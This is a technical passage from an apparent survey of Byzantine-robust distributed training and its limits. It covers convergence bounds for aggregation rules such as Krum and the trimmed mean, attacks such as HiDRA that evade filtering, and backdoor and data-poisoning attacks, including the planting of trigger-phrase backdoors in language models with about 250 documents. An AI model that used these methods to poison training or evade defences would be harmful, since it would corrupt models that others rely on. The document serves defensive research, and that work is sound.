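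κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For a fixed κ, this is of order f/n, the best possible order. But because of the constant 8, the lemma improves on Krum's own bound only when fewer than about one worker in ten is Byzantine. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, the factor is 2, so the lemma raises Krum's coefficient from 7.8 to 17.5. With 1 of 100, it lowers the coefficient from 5.9 to 0.56.

In experiments, mixing helped well outside that range. *Fixing by Mixing* trained an image classifier on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and divided the data so unevenly that many workers had examples of only a few digits. The workers sent momentum vectors. The table shows the worst result over five attacks, using the highest accuracy each run reached. Bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, averages random groups of vectors before applying the aggregation rule.

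| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Training without attackers reached 98 per cent. Bucketing can backfire because the four false vectors may fall into four different groups, which would spoil four of the nine groups when 17 workers are split into groups of at most two. Mixing was not best in every test. Under the small shift, the geometric median reached 92 per cent alone and 81 per cent with mixing. The result for the trimmed mean is hard to reconcile with the theory, because its κ is already of the best order and the lemma does not guarantee any improvement. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that analysing average cases rather than worst cases could explain it.

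### How κ enters a convergence bound

When workers hold different data, each honest worker i has its own loss Qᵢ, and the aim is to minimise the average Q of the honest losses. Two constants, G and B, describe how much the workers differ. At every parameter setting,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers. G limits their disagreement at points where the overall gradient is zero, and B limits how much the disagreement grows with that gradient. Two one-parameter examples separate them. If half of the workers have only examples with the label 0 and half only the label 2, their gradients are x and x − 2. The spread is 1 everywhere, so G = 1 and B = 0. If instead the gradients are 0.5x for half of the workers and 1.5x for the rest, everyone agrees on the minimum at 0 but not on the steepness. The spread is then 0.25x², so G = 0 and B = 0.5. *Fixing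 by Mixing* uses only G, an assumption that already fails for ordinary least-squares regression.

Suppose first that workers send exact gradients and the learning rate is 1/L. One step with error Δ lowers the loss by at least (‖∇Q‖² − Δ²)/(2L), as in the analysis by Yin and colleagues. An (f, κ)-robust rule guarantees Δ² ≤ κ(G² + B²‖∇Q‖²). Substituting this, adding up T steps and dividing by T gives

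average of ‖∇Q‖² ≤ [ 2L(Q(x₁) − Q_min)/T + κG² ] / (1 − κB²).

The first term vanishes as training goes on, and κG²/(1 − κB²) remains. The bound requires κB² < 1, because otherwise the permitted error can be as large as the gradient itself, whatever its size. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, a rule with the best possible κ tolerates B up to 1.7, while Krum's proven coefficient allows B only up to 0.36.

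Mini-batch noise adds V to the expected spread of the honest vectors, so it enters the floor in the same place. Ruan, Wang and Liu prove that the average squared gradient falls at the rate 1/√T towards a floor of order

(κV + κG²) / (1 − κB²).

If workers send momentum instead, the term with V disappears but κG²/(1 − κB²) remains, because a hospital with unusual patients has an unusual gradient in every round. *Fixing by Mixing* bounds the spread of the honest momentum vectors by about 3V(1 − β)/(1 + β) + 3G², and only the first term shrinks as β approaches 1.

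When workers have similar data, the floor without momentum can be too high to be useful. In the noisy million-parameter example, where √V is 10 and the gradient has length 1, Krum's κ of 7.8 makes √(κV) about 28. Momentum with β = 0.999 lowers this to about 0.6, as long as the true gradient changes slowly.

Ruan and colleagues tested both floors by training a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. When the workers had similar data but used one image per mini-batch, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. With very different data and 64 images per mini-batch, momentum barely reduced the gap. With four attackers and both difficulties present, momentum helped under every attack but never closed the gap. A larger network on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern.

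They also bound the loss itself under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ‖∇Q‖² ≥ 2μ(Q − Q_min) everywhere. The final loss then exceeds its minimum by at most the same floors divided by μ. The two-valley landscape violates this condition because the gradient is zero at the bad minimum, but the loss there is above Q_min.

### Matching lower bounds

Ruan and colleagues prove that no analysis based on (f, κ)-robustness alone can lower these floors by more than a constant factor. They construct a rule that uses up the permitted error in every round, always in a way that pushes training towards a skewed objective. The idea is easy to see with a loss of x²/2, whose gradient is x. Suppose the rule always returns the honest average minus √(κ(G² + B²x²)), the largest error the definition allows. Training stops where the two cancel, so

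x² = κ(G² + B²x²), which gives x² = κG²/(1 − κB²).

The squared gradient at that point equals the floor. Without momentum, a similar construction with G = 0 shows that the floor from noise is also unavoidable.

These lower bounds concern the worst rule with a given κ. They do not show that Krum or the trimmed mean would end at the floor in practice. A separate result, which *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* reports from earlier work, covers every algorithm: on some losses, the final squared gradient is at least

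(G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

and no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). Putting the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), into the floor of Ruan and colleagues gives G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). This is four times the universal limit, so a better algorithm could gain at most that constant over an ideal rule.

This is because the server cannot tell which workers are attackers, as with 16 zeros and four ones. Suppose 16 workers have a loss with its minimum at 0 and four have one with its minimum at 1. If the four are attackers, the right answer is 0. If the attackers are four of the 16, the right answer is 0.25. Any answer is off by at least 0.125 in one of these cases. Using records of earlier rounds defeats attackers who hide in noise, but it does not help here because an honest worker with unusual data behaves the same way in every round.

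### The definition still permits the 2018 attack

The inequality bounds the length of the whole error and leaves open how the error is distributed. If honest workers have similar data, their spread is about dσ², so the permitted error is

√(κd) · σ,

and all of it may sit in one coordinate. Even a rule with the smallest possible κ, 0.33, could be off by 577σ in one weight of a million-parameter model.

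Krum does allow errors of this kind. Suppose the honest vectors have spread s, are all equally far apart, and do not differ in the direction of the attackers' error E. By the same comparison of scores as in the 2018 attack, Krum selects the false vector as long as

E² < s · n/(n − 2f).

In a model with at least n − f parameters, Krum's κ* is thus at least n/(n − 2f). With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, this bound is 1.67, tighter than the 1.29 from the example with ones and zeros.

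When Krum has as many attackers as its 2017 definition allows, n is 2f + 3 and κ* lies between (2f + 3)/3 and about 1.9(f + 3). Both bounds grow in proportion to f, so the permitted error is of order √(f·d)·σ, the same order as the leeway El Mhamdi and colleagues found in 2018. With 27 of 57 workers Byzantine and 80,000 parameters, the bounds put the permitted error between 1,230σ and 2,160σ. The one-coordinate attack on the original Krum reached 1,470σ.

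MultiKrum reduces the error from the same attack, but the error still grows in proportion to √d. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, it averages the four false vectors with 12 honest ones, which leaves a quarter of the error, or about 320σ in a million-parameter model.

The coefficient κ does not distinguish these rules from ones that protect each coordinate. The coordinate-wise median has a proven κ of 7.1, close to Krum's 7.8. But the median satisfies the inequality separately in every coordinate, so its error in each one is at most 2.7 times the honest standard deviation there. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that robustness in every coordinate implies robustness of the whole vector with the same κ. Krum is a counterexample to the converse.

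Two things limit the harm under these theorems. First, momentum shrinks the honest spread, and the permitted error shrinks with it. In a million-parameter model, a β of 0.99 cuts Krum's permitted error from roughly 1,200σ to about 90σ. Second, the floor means training cannot stay indefinitely at points where the gradient is much longer than √κ·G, so attackers cannot keep a weight displaced where the gradient pushes strongly against the displacement.

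Neither limit stops attackers from moving the model along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The momentum theorems set the learning rate and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T, so the permitted error per round shrinks like T^(−1/4). But the sum of the learning rates over T rounds grows like √T. An error that always points the same way can therefore move a weight by an amount of order T^(1/4), while honest noise moves it by an amount that does not grow with T. The gradient still goes to zero, but the attackers can choose where along the flat direction the model ends up.

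### Estimators that remove the factor √d

Statisticians had a way to remove √d from the error before Krum existed. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) estimates the mean of normally distributed data with unit variance in every direction. When an attacker corrupts a share ε of the samples, the estimate's error is at most of order ε√(log(1/ε)), regardless of the dimension. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed versions meant for practical use, with the same bound.

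These methods find the direction in which the received vectors vary most. If the variance there is close to what honest vectors would produce, the server returns the average. Otherwise it removes or downweights vectors that lie far out in that direction, then repeats the process. Suppose a share ε of the vectors is false, and all of these lie at distance D from the honest average in the same direction. They move the plain average by εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along that direction. If the server accepts a variance of at most 9s², where s² is the largest honest variance in any direction, they can move the average by at most 3s·√(ε/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.2 that is 1.5s. This limits the length of the whole error vector, so it also limits the error in each coordinate.

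A filter's error depends on how it removes outliers. The 2019 survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* describes an earlier filter whose error grew with the logarithm of the dimension even though it removed only outliers.

The direction of greatest variance is hard to compute for large models. With a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries, and standard methods take time of order d³ to find its main direction, where d is the number of parameters. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, point out that practical versions therefore cut each vector into short chunks and filter each chunk separately. Their attack, HiDRA, produces nearly the largest undetectable error in every chunk at once. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared chunk errors, so a million parameters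 in chunks of 1,000 give a total error about 32 times that of a single chunk. With a fixed chunk size, the error therefore grows in proportion to √d again. When HiDRA corrupted 20 per cent of the vectors, several models fell from over 80 per cent accuracy to below 10, while earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 points.

Choudhary and colleagues called this bottleneck fundamental because they showed that a fast dimension-free rule would also yield a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance for certain inputs. Two of the three then helped to build such a rule. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, which uses a randomised procedure to approximate that direction in time almost proportional to n·d. It needs no chunks, and it replaces the fixed threshold, which an attacker could aim just below, with a check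 on whether the filtering has converged. It ran about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering at 1,000 dimensions, and more than 300 times as fast above 8,000. It withstood ten attacks, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent when nobody attacked. The proof requires that attackers control less than a twelfth of the vectors, which allows one Byzantine worker among 20, but in the tests RandEigen still worked when they controlled a fifth.

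When there are few workers, removing d from the formula improves the bound less than it appears to. The bound of Lee and colleagues is a multiple of s, the largest standard deviation, in any direction, of the honest vectors actually received. Sixteen vectors can vary in at most 15 independent directions, so at least one of these holds a fifteenth of their total variance. With a million parameters and independent noise, s is therefore at least about 250σ, although no single coordinate varies by more than a few σ. For a fixed number of workers, s still grows with √d. Compared with a bound based on the total variance, the gain is at most a factor of about 4 in distance, and it becomes large only when there are many more workers.

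The small shift exploits this. If four of 20 workers shift every coordinate by 0.16σ, they add about 4,100σ² to the variance along their common direction, while honest noise alone produces about 62,500σ² in its main directions. A filter that examines one round at a time cannot distinguish the shift from honest noise. Lee and colleagues warn in general terms that an attack might bias each training step only slightly and still reach a malicious goal, but they leave such attacks to future work.

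## 2019 to 2026: damage that low training loss does not reveal

Attackers who slightly bias every training step may aim to change how the model behaves on inputs outside the honest workers' data, rather than to reduce its accuracy. A convergence theorem bounds only the loss on the honest workers' data, so attackers can do this while keeping that loss low.

### A backdoor inside the noise

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger that the attackers chose. *A Little Is Enough* adapts the small shift to plant one. The Byzantine workers train a copy of the model with the loss

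w · (loss on triggered images) + (1 − w) · (distance from the honest average),

where w is between 0 and 1. The distance counts each coordinate's displacement in units of zσⱼ, with z the size of the shift and σⱼ the honest standard deviation. The attackers then clip every coordinate to within zσⱼ of the honest mean, and all of them send the result.

In the experiments, 12 of 51 workers were Byzantine, and both z and w were 0.2. In every round the attackers took 1,000 random images, set a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner to full brightness and labelled the images as class 0. The table shows the model's accuracy on ordinary images and the share of triggered images it assigned to class 0.

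| Images | Averaging, no attack | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, triggered | – | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.6% | 59.1% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, triggered | – | 7.3% | 80.7% | 95.1% | 84.3% |

On MNIST the three robust rules lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, and the trigger worked almost every time. On CIFAR-10 they lost 4 to 8 points. Baruch and colleagues think a loss of that size would probably not raise suspicion on a new task, where the expected accuracy is unknown. The attack failed against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, where the trigger worked on 7.3 per cent of images, no more than the share a ten-class model would normally assign to one class.

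As with the small shift, the robust rules did worse than averaging because they favour values near the middle. By the same rough calculation, a displacement of 0.2σ shifts the result by the full 0.2σ under Krum, almost as much under Bulyan and about 0.19σ under the trimmed mean, but only about 0.05σ under averaging.

This advantage disappears when the attackers use a larger displacement. In a second MNIST test, with z = 1 and w = 0.5, averaging let through 0.24σ, more than the full displacement in the first test. The trigger worked every time on the model trained with averaging, which still scored 95.6 per cent on ordinary images, higher than models trained with the other rules.

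A small example shows why a low honest loss does not rule out damage. Suppose a linear classifier has one extra input, which is 1 if a corner of the image is white and 0 otherwise, and no honest image has a white corner. The honest loss is then the same for any weight on that input, so convergence theorems hold equally for a weight of 0 and a weight of 1,000.

A per-coordinate bound would protect this weight. All honest workers send exactly zero for it, so the median is zero. In a real network, though, the trigger acts through weights that ordinary images also use. Honest gradients for those weights vary, and the attackers keep their values within that variation, as the results for Bulyan and the trimmed mean show.

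To rule out backdoors, a theorem would have to bound how far the attacked model's outputs can differ from those of an honestly trained model on inputs that no honest worker holds. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, a convergence guarantee gives such a bound, because a loss within ε of the minimum puts the parameters within √(2ε/μ) of the best ones, which limits the change in any output. This argument fails for neural networks, whose loss is nearly flat in some directions, and the theorems for Krum, Bulyan and (f, κ)-robust rules don't replace it. DRACO recovers the honest sum of gradients exactly, so it blocks a backdoor that arrives as a false gradient, but it cannot remove one that is already in the training data.

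### Rare inputs as triggers

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) use triggers with no added pattern, choosing natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in the training or test data. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, and labelled them as trucks.

In one simulation of federated learning with 200 clients, ten clients took part in each round, and an attacker took part once every ten rounds. The attacker trained on a mixture of ordinary images and mislabelled planes, and kept its model within a fixed distance of the global one. With a well-chosen distance, this attack got past norm clipping, added noise, the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum. Across the tasks tested, the attack worked when 0.5 to 1 per cent of all clients were malicious.

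Krum could strengthen the attack. It outputs one client's model, so when it selects the poisoned one, that model replaces the global model without being averaged with honest updates. Attackers who could change only their data did less well, because training on the mislabelled planes moved their models far enough for Krum and Multi-Krum to reject them on CIFAR-10.

The same distance test rejects honest clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Rejecting these clients also helps the attackers, since correctly labelled examples from honest clients tend to erase the backdoor.

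They also prove that backdoors are hard to avoid in principle. If tiny changes to the rare inputs, known as adversarial perturbations, would make the network give the attackers' labels, then a nearby setting of the weights gives those labels on the unchanged inputs and leaves all the ordinary predictions as they were. Solving a system of linear equations for the change in one layer's weights gives this setting. The equations are solvable if the layer's activations on all the examples, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are examples. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 50,000 units.

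Wang and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples. This result applies to guarantees that cover every nearby setting of the weights. The theorem does not show that Byzantine workers can steer training to a backdoored setting, so a guarantee about only the weights that training ends with might be easier to obtain.

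Inspecting the finished model is hard too. "Attack of the Tails" shows that deciding whether a network agrees everywhere with a given labelling function is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper also constructs a network that is wrong only where the average of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Its proof sketch sets the threshold at one half, but for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that region covers half the space. A threshold of three quarters repairs the argument. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability of landing in the region is then below e⁻³⁸⁴. Outside the region, the gradient does not indicate where it lies.

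Researchers have kept proposing attacks and defences since then. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) includes a chart showing which published attacks outperformed which others. According to its subtitle, *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) is only a step "toward a theory" of such backdoors. *SoK* (2026) examines whether attacks by several workers are stronger because they split the trigger or simply because there are more attackers.

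### The same training loss, a worse model on new data

Byzantine workers can also harm a model's performance on ordinary new data. The excess loss on new data has two parts. The optimisation error is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible training loss. Convergence theorems bound this error. The generalisation error is the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training examples.

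Byzantine workers cause hardly more optimisation error than workers with bad data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares Byzantine attacks with data poisoning, in which a worker computes its gradients correctly but from corrupted examples. Its bounds assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ and honest workers whose gradients differ by at most G. If f of the n workers are poisoned, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess training loss below the order of (f/n)·G²/μ. The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves the same order against f Byzantine workers.

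Experiments nevertheless kept showing worse results on new data under Byzantine attacks. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) explains this with algorithmic stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one honest training example changes the trained model's expected loss on any input by at most ε. Its expected generalisation error is then also at most ε, because an algorithm that barely reacts to one example cannot do much better on that example than on a fresh one.

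They analyse a rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, gradients are no longer than C, and each worker holds m examples. After T rounds with learning rate γ, the stability is at most

- 2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)) with Byzantine workers,
- 2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)) with poisoned data.

Here κ is the coefficient in a stricter form of (f, κ)-robustness, which measures spread by the largest variance in any direction. With 4 of 20 workers misbehaving, f/(n − f) is 0.25 and √κ is at least 0.58.

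Upper bounds alone do not prove a gap, so Boudou and colleagues also construct an attack. Their example has 15 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter θ. The loss on an example z is zθ, so the gradient is z. Five honest workers hold only examples with z = C, and the other five hold only examples with z = −C. The Byzantine workers all send 2C. SMEA averages the ten values with the smallest variance, which are the five at 2C and the five at C. The average is 1.5C, so θ falls by 1.5γC in every round.

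If one honest example changes from C to 0, the Byzantine workers see the slightly different gradient and send an enormous value. SMEA discards it and averages the ten honest vectors, so θ hardly moves. With the original example, θ drifts by 1.5γCT.

An optimisation bound cannot reveal this because it tracks the honest loss in one run, whereas stability compares two runs. In the first run the honest examples cancel, so the average training loss is zero at every θ and stays at its minimum while the parameter drifts.

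A poisoned worker cannot carry out the attack because it commits to its data before training, so it cannot switch when one honest example changes, and its gradients have norm at most C. It can still exploit how SMEA selects vectors. One changed example can make SMEA swap f of its n − f selected vectors, which produces the term f/(n − f).

The proof of the gap covers cases where at least a third of the workers are Byzantine (f ≥ n/3). In these cases, the generalisation error is larger under the Byzantine attack than under any poisoning attack by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when f = n/3 and 3.3 when 27 of 57 workers are Byzantine. For smaller shares, such as 4 of 20, the evidence is a simulation with 15 workers in which the Byzantine attack did more harm for every f from 1 to 7. It is not known whether the gap for these smaller shares is more than a constant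 factor.

There is still no stability bound for neural networks that stays small over a long run. The convex bound grows with the number of rounds, T. With γ = 0.01, C = 1, T = 10,000 and 1,000 examples per worker, it is at least 115 when 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, compared with about 0.01 when all are honest. Boudou and colleagues also give results for smooth non-convex losses, but their separation theorem is for convex ones.

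### Can data do what gradients do?

Boudou and colleagues suggest requiring workers to prove cryptographically that their updates come from data they committed to in advance. This would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data. How much that helps depends on what an attacker can achieve with data alone.

For one class of problems, restricting an attacker to fabricating data does not help. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. The paper proves that a gradient attack can bring the global model to a chosen target exactly when some fabricated dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target.

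Suppose that 19 honest users have plenty of data and local models at 0, and that the penalty is the squared distance between each local model and the global model. The global model is then the average of the local ones, so an attacker who wants to move it to 1 needs a local model at 20. A gradient attacker can send the gradients that such a model would produce. A data poisoner fabricates many examples labeled to match that model, and ordinary training on them produces the local model and its gradients.

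The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack whose vectors converge. It also requires that any group of users who supply enough consistent data recover the models they prefer, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear and logistic regression. In their experiments, replacing the squared distance in the penalty with a smoothed version of the unsquared distance stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily. With an unsquared distance, the global model in the example would be the median of the local models, which stays at 0.

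The evidence for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) start from a malicious gradient and search for images whose gradients come close to it. An exact match is generally impossible because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the model has parameters. The attacker has unusual access, since it knows the current weights and makes new poisoned images at every step.

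With plain SGD and averaging, three of four runs diverged when 1 per cent of the images were poisoned to imitate the small shift. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10 per cent, accepted about nine in ten of these images, and 5 per cent poison sharply reduced accuracy. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, the model stayed usable. With 20 per cent poison, its best accuracy fell from 67.1 to about 62 per cent and took 17 to 34 epochs to reach instead of 4. When the malicious gradients were sent directly, accuracy fell to the level of guessing under both optimisers, even at 1 per cent. So data poisoning can ruin a neural network, but less reliably than malicious gradients, and none of these works extends the equivalence theorem to neural networks.

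An attacker with a narrower goal needs far less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

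For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If 20 workers shared that data equally, a single worker could hold all the poison in 0.003 per cent of its share, follow the protocol exactly and send a gradient affected by poison in at most 250 rounds. Error bounds proportional to f/n reveal little about such an attack. They correctly predict that the loss on clean data hardly changes, but the model still learns the backdoor.

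Bareilles and colleagues cite the links between gradient attacks and poisoning, including this result, as a reason to improve robust aggregation even outside distributed training. This is a good reason when poison must push the model hard to do harm. For a rare trigger, a useful theorem would have to bound the model's behaviour after the trigger in terms of the number of poisoned examples, because a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the data as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues report experiments but do not prove such a theorem.

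They also found that attacks needed fewer poisoned documents when these were spread over many batches than when they were packed into a few, and suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German weakened slowly under further clean training, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the safety training that developers apply before release.
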